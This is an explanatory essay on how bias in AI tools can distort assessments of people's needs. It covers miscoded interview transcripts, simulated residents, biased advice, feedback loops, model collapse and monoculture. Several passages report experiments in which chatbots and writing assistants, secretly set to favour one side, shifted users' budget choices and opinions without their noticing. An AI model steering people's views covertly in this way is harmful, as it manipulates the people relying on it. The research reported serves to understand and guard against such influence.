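A high overall accuracy score can easily hide systematic errors in how a model records people's needs. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 refugees describe discrimination at clinics, and a model codes 25 of them as needing medical treatment instead but codes everyone else correctly. The model is 97.5% accurate, yet the agency's report understates discrimination by a quarter. Because all 25 errors go in the same direction, a larger survey would not cancel them out.

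Some models also seemed to react to single words. They coded some transcripts as about education because children came up, even when nobody had mentioned learning. Nearly all of the 14 models had disproportionate trouble with physical safety, while only three did with medical treatment. Marston and colleagues suggest that people speak plainly about hunger or illness but describe danger indirectly, sometimes because being explicit is risky.

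These weaknesses are real but hard to measure. Only 19 transcripts were about discrimination, so a strong model and a weak one could differ by as few as three transcripts. The human coders also disagreed on about eight of the 150 transcripts and had particular trouble with inclusivity and "Other", so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible readings of ambiguous answers.

The test may also have been easier than real work. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the transcripts from the researchers' outlines. The researchers found no sign that this gave it an advantage, but couldn't rule one out. KoboToolbox develops AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the result, although the human coders worked separately from the people who wrote the models' instructions. On the other hand, the experts had time and a careful codebook, which staff in a real emergency often lack.

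All the transcripts were in English, which few refugees speak at home. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, prepared 100 crisis scenarios in English and 29 other languages and compared how people and models judged their urgency. People's answers were consistent across languages, but Llama 3.2's labels for one scenario ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. The human comparison was small, and Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, so a stronger model might do much better. Still, Ticona and Anastasopoulos focused on open models because small charities and local governments are more likely to be able to afford and adapt them.

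### Residents whom nobody asked

A coded interview at least starts with something a person said. To simulate a resident, a researcher gives a language model a persona, which is a description of a person such as a 45-year-old tenant who drives to work, and asks how that person would answer a question.

*From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) does this for transport policy. Its personas draw on survey data about people's backgrounds, politics, travel habits and attitudes to climate change. The researchers add a six-point answer scale, the persona's previous answers and sometimes news of an event, and the model then gives a reason and a level of support. The prompt also includes current levels of support in the state and the country, so if the simulated public resembles the real one, part of the resemblance may come from those figures.

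In city planning, researchers have built systems around such personas. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes one in which simulated residents comment on a proposal, a planning model revises it, and the residents comment again.

There is a serious case for using AI to simulate residents. Public meetings suit people who have a free evening and a way to get there, so Mrs Ellis can't attend if there is no bus. A simulation could include someone like her and test dozens of possible bus routes before the council paid for a survey. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* argues that simulation can make planning more inclusive by bringing in more perspectives.

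The method has also produced some good results. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a model the backgrounds of real survey respondents to see whether its answers would reproduce human patterns, and called the results "silicon samples". Later work has shown that models can predict the average results of survey experiments. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) reports that residents agreed closely with satisfaction ratings from an old model, GPT-3.5, with exact matches in 86% of 50 samples. For planning experts, the figure was 84%. But this was a preliminary check of whether the model's ratings and reasons seemed sound, which is an easier test than predicting what particular residents would say for themselves.

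Probably the strongest result comes from a 2024 study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. Its simulations of them reproduced their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This could let a council put new questions to simulations of people it has already interviewed, but it does not help with people nobody has interviewed, whom simulation is supposed to include.

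Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson set out the main objection in a 2025 paper. Training text seldom records who wrote it, so a model asked to answer as a blind person draws partly on what sighted people have written about blindness, a problem they call misportrayal. They also argue that models flatten groups, giving less varied answers than a real group would. They found evidence of both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups. Some changes to the prompts reduced the problems, and they accept that simulation may be worthwhile in some cases, such as to supplement human participants.

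Research on surveys has produced similar findings. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by James Bisbee and colleagues, in which simulated answers matched broad averages but varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt.

A recent test in planning found the same combination. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared the model Qwen with participants in an experiment about affordable housing. The experiment measured how support for a project changed with its distance from people's homes, and whether that change differed by political party or housing tenure. Qwen came close to the human result for one overall contrast, but it understated that contrast among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents. Its answers also depended on the order of the questions,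 and they typically had about a tenth of the variance of people's answers (median ratio 0.099).

A hypothetical example shows why that matters to a council. Suppose residents rate a housing project from 1 to 7, and 40% give it a 2 while 60% give it a 6. The average is 4.4. In the simulation, 60% give it a 4 and 40% give it a 5, so the average is still 4.4, but the variance falls from 3.84 to 0.24, a ratio of 0.06. A council relying on the simulation would conclude that the town mildly approves of the project, and would not learn that residents are split until the planning meeting.

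A planner could therefore reasonably use simulation to find confusing questions in a draft survey or to roughly estimate average support. It is much less suited to finding out who objects and how strongly, which is often the reason for consulting people.

A simulated answer is closer to what Bradshaw calls comparative need, because it is inferred from writing by or about similar people. It is not felt or expressed need, since nobody felt the need or asked for anything. A simulation of a woman of 84 who lives alone might well produce a request for company, like the one Mrs Ellis made. But a council that has never spoken to Mrs Ellis's neighbour cannot know whether the neighbour would ask for the same thing.

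Planners can also use language models to help real residents take part. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), participants discussed a proposal for a street with two AI agents, one meant to help them understand it and the other to help them reflect on it. They also voted on parts of the proposal and could send comments to the city.

Of the six features in the proposal, parking drew the most disapproval, at 10.5%, yet participants ranked it fourth. Many people praised the sponge pavement in their comments, but it tied for last in the ranking. The researchers think both responses were genuine, since people can like a feature and still care more about others. The proposal was fairly uncontroversial, so the researchers have not yet tested the method on a street that divides its residents.

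## How far do people's judgements follow the advice?

A model's bias affects people only if a planner acts on its advice, and how far people follow such advice varies a great deal. In some experiments, participants picked up a model's bias without noticing, while child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania regularly overruled a model's score.

### Measuring the pull of advice

Psychologists measure the influence of advice with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

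weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner first gives home care 30% of a budget, then sees a model's recommendation of 10% and settles on 22%. The planner has moved 8 of the 20 percentage points towards the recommendation, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the planner had ignored the advice and 1 if the planner had adopted it.

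A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the planner's estimates are typically off by s points and the model's by m points, in unrelated directions, and the model also leans b points to one side. The weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

best weight = s² ÷ (s² + m² + b²)

If s and m are both 6 and the model has no lean, the best weight is 0.5, so the planner should have moved slightly further towards the advice. If the model leans 10 points low, the best weight is 36 ÷ 172, or about 0.21, and the planner has given the advice twice that weight. But a planner who doesn't know about the lean has no reason to discount the advice.

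The measure also requires a first estimate, and an officer who reads the summary of Mrs Ellis's file before thinking about her care hasn't made one.

### How advice changes a decision

Advice can shift people's judgements through anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. An officer who would have given Mrs Ellis seven hours of care might settle on five after seeing a prediction of four, even while thinking four is too low.

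Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when available information indicates that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two kinds of error that result from it. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on a mistaken recommendation.

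People may also accept advice selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Decisions can therefore be unequal even when the score is fair.

Finally, advice can frame the problem before anyone weighs the options. If a summary describes Mrs Ellis's loneliness as a need for a befriender, the officer may carefully compare two befriending schemes and never think of the bus. Even if the officer rejected the scheme the software recommends, the summary would still have narrowed the choice.

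### Splitting a budget with a partisan chatbot

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a budget official's work. In it, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each acted as a city mayor and divided some remaining funds among four services. Each person proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and made a final decision. The chatbots all ran on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave one version a liberal bias and another a conservative bias, and a third version was neutral.

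Even people whose chatbot leaned towards the other party moved towards that party's side. The table shows their average change, in percentage points of the budget.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Four of these eight changes were significant at the 5% level relative to members of the same party who used the neutral chatbot: both changes for education, the Democrats' change for veterans and the Republicans' change for public safety. Weights of advice can't be calculated from these changes alone, because the calculation also needs the split that the chatbot recommended to each person.

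Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the conversations. The chatbots did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values, but they emphasised different subjects. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness. The influence therefore seems to have come at least partly from framing.

In a separate task, people used the chatbots to learn about little-known political topics, such as multifamily housing. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. A council therefore can't assume that a model won't affect its staff's opinions just because nobody instructed it to favour a side.

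### Influence without agreement

Planners also write reports, increasingly with software that suggests the next sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people each wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

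People who wrote with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

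Convenience probably explains some of the effect on the posts, because the fastest writers were the most affected. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task, but a later study by some of the same researchers did. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) explains that in one of them, the researchers recorded people's views on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance. After people wrote with a biased assistant, their views moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change.

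Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a shift of almost half a point on a five-point scale. In the other experiment, on standardised tests in education, the assistant changed people's views more than a plain list of its arguments did. Views also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its suggestions. An officer's view of the case may therefore change even if they delete every suggested sentence.

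Repeated advice can even change the judgements people make before they see the advice on a new case. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. People then saw the answer of an AI system biased towards "sad" and could change their own. Before they used the AI, they called about 50% of the groups sad, the correct share. By the last round with it, they called 61% sad in their first answers.

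The researchers also varied who gave the second answer and who people thought had given it. The table shows how often people changed their own answer after a disagreement.

| Real source of the answer | People thought it was an AI | People thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

People gave way much more often when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI, whether or not they were. But half a second leaves little time to form a firm opinion, so these figures may be a poor guide to how an officer who has spent an hour with Mrs Ellis would respond.

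People can also learn good judgement this way. In another task, they estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After practice with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After practice with one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, their own estimates rose by about two points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that AI suggestions could strengthen or reverse gender stereotypes in people's answers, depending on the suggestions.

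### Does it help to know about the bias?

Many people don't notice that advice is slanted. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of the people who agreed with their assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it. Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias. They did not detect a smaller shift among those people than among the others, but the study may have been too small to show one. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed less affected in a few comparisons.

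Warnings did not help in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whether people read them before writing or straight afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

In a more recent experiment, however, ChatGPT was less able to persuade people who had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes conversations with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, in which ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject.

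The type of warning may explain the difference. This one linked the model to a political opponent. People also knew that ChatGPT was arguing with them, whereas a suggestion in a draft can soon feel like one's own sentence. However, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and to defend the consensus among economists, so the warning probably led some people to reject good advice.

### Recommendations and flags

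The form of the advice can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers varied his race and religion at random. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought he might become violent, call the police. Without AI advice, neither group was significantly more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men.

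Other participants got advice from a language model, which the researchers had deliberately biased for some of them. The advice was either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a flag that appeared only when the model detected a risk of violence.

With biased recommendations, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men. If they called the police for 25% of white men, for example, they would do so for about 34% of Black men. The ratio for non-experts was almost the same (1.55), so clinical training did not appear to reduce the bias. With biased flags, neither group showed a significant racial difference.

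This does not prove that flags remove the racial gap. The clinicians' odds ratio with flags was 1.12, and its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 1.65) overlaps widely with the one for recommendations (1.06 to 2.25). The evidence that people followed flags less than recommendations is clearer. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.8, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. But people also followed the unbiased model less when it gave flags. Its recommendations multiplied the odds by 2.7 for clinicians and 2.9 for non-experts, while its flags multiplied them by only 1.6 and 1.2.

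A flag isn't neutral either. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article, argues that software that only describes a situation can still favour certain goals and values. In the crisis-line experiment, for instance, somebody chose to flag the risk that the patient would be violent, when they could have flagged the risk that the police would hurt him.

### Workers who overruled the Allegheny score

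People can also rely on algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control over the result. They note that researchers have mostly found aversion when the task is to predict what people will do, and automation bias when the task has an answer that someone could in principle know, such as a diagnosis. Assessing need involves both kinds of task.

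Their own study looked at Allegheny County's child-welfare score. After the county introduced it, a technical fault fed wrong data into some scores. The fault usually had only a mild effect, but it let the researchers compare the score workers saw with the one they should have seen.

The highest scores came with a "mandatory" label, which meant that a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Even so, workers investigated only 66% of the cases with this label, and 57% of those given it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest.

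They took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of all cases, but they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still consult the details of the call and the family's records. The fault had corrupted the score but not the records behind it. A bias in the records themselves, as in the example of the villagers' home care, would be much harder to notice.

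Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined whether the Allegheny workers also corrected the tool's racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* after the county supplied better data.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
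|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workers reduced the disparity the tool would have produced by itself. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and the hypothetical rule in their comparison would have meant investigating 58% of all children, more than the workers did. The gap hardly changed from the period before the tool. The much larger reduction that Rittenhouse and colleagues found concerned only the highest-risk reports.

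It is also unclear whether workers using the tool made more accurate decisions than the tool alone. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the order reversed, with 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for workers using it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) says the original study showed that workers overrode "erroneous decisions", but the corrected figures do not show how many of the decisions were errors.

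### A score that may help without being followed

The best evidence on real decisions comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could look up a score that, like Allegheny's, predicted removal from home. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

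The teams did not simply follow the score. They investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones whether or not they had the score, and having it did not increase the total number of investigations. Yet children whose scores were available to the teams went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children.

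The teams could already see nearly all the information in the score, so it is not obvious why the score would help. Grimon and Mills think it saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history. The meeting notes suggest that teams with the score paid more attention to what it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. If so, the score helped by changing what the teams discussed, which could not be detected by measuring how closely their decisions matched the score.

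The health results are promising but not conclusive. The drop in the index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had not specified the index in advance. All six of its components fell, but none of the drops is significant on its own, including the one in injuries (p = 0.068). The trial found no significant change in repeat reports or removals from home, although it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

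The findings on inequality are less certain still. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by at least half, but none of these changes was statistically significant. When teams had the score, they investigated far fewer Black children with below-median scores, at a rate similar to that for other children, but only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black.

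### When can people catch a mistake?

Professional training does not seem to be enough. The clinicians in the crisis-line experiment were experts, but they had only a short summary about the caller. The child-welfare workers had the details of the call and the family's records, and those in Colorado could also discuss the case with colleagues. Having information about the case that does not come from the advice may matter more than expertise, although none of these studies varied the two independently.

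Time probably matters as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure, and finds less over-reliance when people have to answer for their decisions. Training may also help. The Colorado county trained its workers with examples in which the score should not decide the matter, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no history.

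The Allegheny workers had learned to read the records without a score, which may also have helped them question the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced will be as good at this.

These conditions are harder to meet with a summary than with a score. A worker who is given a score also has the file and can compare the two. The officer reads the summary instead of Mrs Ellis's file, and so has nothing to compare it with.

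### From the laboratory to a care package

Most participants in these experiments with language models were members of the public who answered questions about opinions or imaginary cases, and none was a planner deciding what a real person would receive. The researchers had usually made the models favour one side, and they measured the effect soon afterwards. An ordinary model's leaning is probably milder, which would weaken its influence, but a planner may use the model every day, which could strengthen that influence. The studies in Allegheny and Colorado followed real families, but they tested predictive scores rather than language models.

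In the study by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, four models gave housing an average of 8.7% of Spain's social budget. The study did not test how anyone responded to the models' budgets. A planner who would have given housing 2%, and who put a weight of 0.4 on the models' advice, would end up at about 4.7%, but that weight comes from an invented example. A real budget also needs approval from a finance ministry and a parliament.

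An officer's opinion can likewise change without affecting anyone's care. If the council's rules entitle Mrs Ellis to a morning visit, she will get one even if a summary makes her sound slightly more capable than she is. But if she is close to the threshold, she could lose the visit because of the same summary. To find out how often this happens, a council would have to provide AI summaries for a random selection of assessments and compare the care people receive with and without them.

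## Can advice that is followed make later advice more one-sided?

If Mrs Ellis loses her morning visit because of a summary, the council's records will show a woman of 84 who had two falls and no carer. A tool that learns from those records may then rate women like her as less likely to need a carer. This is a feedback loop, in which advice shapes the evidence behind later advice.

A feedback loop can preserve a bias without increasing it. Suppose a council's east and west districts have equal need, but 60% of its records of need come from the east because it opened its first office there. If the council divides assessors' visits in proportion to these records, the east gets 60% of the visits. Those visits then produce 60% of the next year's records, so the split stays the same.

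Now suppose managers concentrate staff where need looks greatest, so that a district's priority grows with the square of its share of the records, s:

next share = s² ÷ (s² + (1 − s)²)

The east's share rises to 69% after one year and 84% after two, although the districts' needs are still equal. A bias grows only if something favours the leading district by more than its existing lead.

### When decisions create the next records

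In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed software that decides where to send police. Their simplest model is an urn in which each ball represents a recorded crime in area A or area B. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which area an officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains a ball for that area.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the bias does not grow on average, but continued patrols do not correct it either. An urn that starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B usually ends up with between 50% and 70% of its balls for A, depending on chance.

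A small real difference between the areas changes the result. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, every visit eventually goes to B, but this can take a very long time. The model's formulas imply that if each area started with 100 records, there would need to be about 3.5 trillion records in total before B had 90% of them.

The loop runs much faster when old records expire, as they do in real software. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in Oakland, California, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. One area had 609 past drug incidents on record and another had 7, although their estimated rates, based on drug use, were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. By those estimates, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but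 did not eliminate it.

In social care, a resident's request for help resembles a reported crime, and a need that an assessor notices on a visit resembles a crime that police discover themselves. Mrs Ellis's neighbour has never asked for help, so the council can learn about her only by visiting. Ensign and colleagues assumed that reports reflect the true crime rate in every area, but they acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption.

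Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If a council makes 900 visits to one area and 100 to another, and a tenth of the visits in each area reveal a need, it has 90 records from the first area and 10 from the second. Dividing each count by the area's share of visits gives 100 for both, though no weighting can help an area that nobody visits. The researchers used a version of this correction that discards some of the records from heavily visited areas. When they applied it to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the predictions fluctuated around the right division.

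These results come from proofs and simulations, and the loop may be weaker where staff use their own judgement. In the Colorado child-welfare trial, teams investigated high-scoring children about as often with the score as without it, so the score would have had little effect on the next set of investigation records. Allegheny's tool had more influence on decisions, so a loop could be stronger there.

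### When retraining settles down

Research on performative prediction studies forecasts that change the outcome they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that such forecasts can make themselves wrong as well as right. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and congest it.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single model if

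ε < γ/β

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects training, and γ how sharply the training penalty rises away from the best fit. The theorem also requires the penalty to have a fairly simple, bowl-like shape. Under these conditions, the model's distance from the final model after each round is at most εβ/γ times what it was before.

The villages that received four hours of home care because few carers would travel there make a simple example. Suppose the council has since hired more carers, and officers would now give villagers seven hours by their own judgement. The tool still predicts four, and officers put a weight of 0.4 on its advice, so villagers get

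0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8 hours

After retraining on these records, the tool predicts 5.8 hours and villagers get 6.5. The next year they get 6.8. The shortfall shrinks to 40% of its previous size each year because officers keep adding their own judgement, so the loop corrects the old bias. If they simply followed the tool, care would stay at four hours and the tool would look perfectly accurate.

A permanent bias in the tool has a different effect. If the officers' judgement is still seven hours but the tool always predicts one hour less than its records suggest, villagers lose 0.4 hours in the first year. Retraining increases the loss each year until the loss levels off at 0.67 hours.

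Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a settled model to an echo chamber, because the data it helped to create no longer contradict it. A different model might still do better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they influence, in a strong statistical sense, even when the model has the highest possible average loss. A council therefore can't rule out a harmful loop by checking the model's predictions against the council's later records.

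People's responses can also contribute to a feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes five types of loop and includes cases in which people act strategically to influence a decision. The women who reported child abuse to get protection from their husbands did this long before there was any software, and the agency's files recorded their reports as evidence of a different need.

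### When models learn from other models' text

A language model's advice can enter later training text through reports, leaflets and web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24% of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

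The share was lower on government and educational sites than on commercial ones. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and local organisations. A village lunch club's page would probably be among the least linked. These figures describe web pages before developers filter them for training.

The fear is model collapse, a decline in quality or variety as models learn from earlier models' output. Suppose 2% of the texts about lonely older people mention a missing bus, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 100 new texts. There is a 13% chance that none of them mentions a missing bus. If none does, a later model trained only on those texts would have no examples of the problem to learn from.

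Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with proofs and experiments in which each model learned only from its predecessor's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that internet data remains available after a model is trained. They also note that when Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output, its error on real text levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

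A simple case shows why keeping old data matters. Suppose each model estimates one average from a batch of texts and then writes a new batch of the same size. If the next model uses only the new batch, a fresh sampling error is added in full every time. After G rounds, the expected squared error is G times the first model's. If the model uses all the batches so far, the latest one is only 1/G of the data, so the total is

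1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

times the first model's error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The limit gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) similarly concludes that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than delaying it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But it counts a lasting loss of performance, compared with training on the same amount of real data, as collapse, while the more hopeful papers examine whether the error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, but expect models to lose some rare material, often at the expense of marginalised groups. *Reviewing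 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

Keeping the original human text in the corpus limits how one-sided later advice becomes, but it also preserves that text's biases and does not stop a model from exaggerating them. In the earlier example about loneliness, post-training turned a 60:40 split between befrienders and buses into 77:23. Suppose 24% of each new training corpus comes from such a model and the rest is human text that still splits 60:40. After several rounds, the model's answers settle at about 89:11. If half of each corpus comes from models, they settle at about 98:2.

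This calculation assumes that developers never change their methods. Visokay and colleagues measured how much AI text is on the web but did not measure how it affects the models trained on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that restaurants overlooked by models could get fewer visits and therefore fewer reviews, making them even less visible in later training text, but they did not observe this loop. Their simulation also suggests that following models' advice need not favour the biggest businesses. In the simulation, if 10% of dining decisions followed that advice, an independent restaurant would gain about $14,000 a year on average and a McDonald's would lose about $42,000.

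### When many institutions make the same mistake

If a council overlooks Mrs Ellis, a charity may still notice her, but that is less likely if both use the same tool. Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm, or on very similar ones, "algorithmic monoculture".

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that relying on the same algorithm can make decisions worse even when the algorithm is more accurate than human judgement. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. If they share a ranking, the second firm has to take the next name on the list. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it assesses the remaining candidates independently. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms would rationally choose the algorithm, although both would do better if neither used it.

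This proves that the loss can happen, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. But overall welfare can remain high even when the same people lose out everywhere.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

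H = observed rate of failure by every system ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

Suppose three services each wrongly turn away 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three turn away the same applicant in one case in 1,000. If they use the same tool on the same information, this happens in one case in ten, which is 100 times as many (H = 100). In experiments on three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it.

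Buying from different suppliers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

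Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job. In a separate simulation where applicants could take only one job each, those who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model.

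Models can also seem more alike than they are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that agreement may simply reflect the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two models always get easy questions right and independently get half of the hard ones right. If half the questions are easy, each model is 75% accurate. From accuracy alone, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 62.5% of questions, but this actually happens on 75% of them.

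When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that every model shares looks like a hard question. In the collection of 71 to 72 leading models, they could not tell whether hard questions or shared mistakes explained the agreement. In a more varied collection of 451 mostly open models, some similarity remained, and it seemed to be linked to the models' origins. The cause makes no difference to an applicant whom every service turns away, but it matters to the institution, because a different supplier won't help with cases that are hard for all models.

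Forecasting raises a similar measurement problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. But it calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, even unrelated forecasts can have strongly correlated errors. If half the events happened, two people who independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at about 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

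Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but a general movement towards the true outcomes explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to follow the models' answers than a busy officer might have.

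### Evidence from outside the loop

A feedback loop is hard to detect using only data the tool has influenced, so an institution also needs some evidence from outside that influence. It can get this by visiting some people chosen at random, for example. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for recommendation software, suggesting that it deliberately try options it is uncertain about instead of always showing the current favourites.

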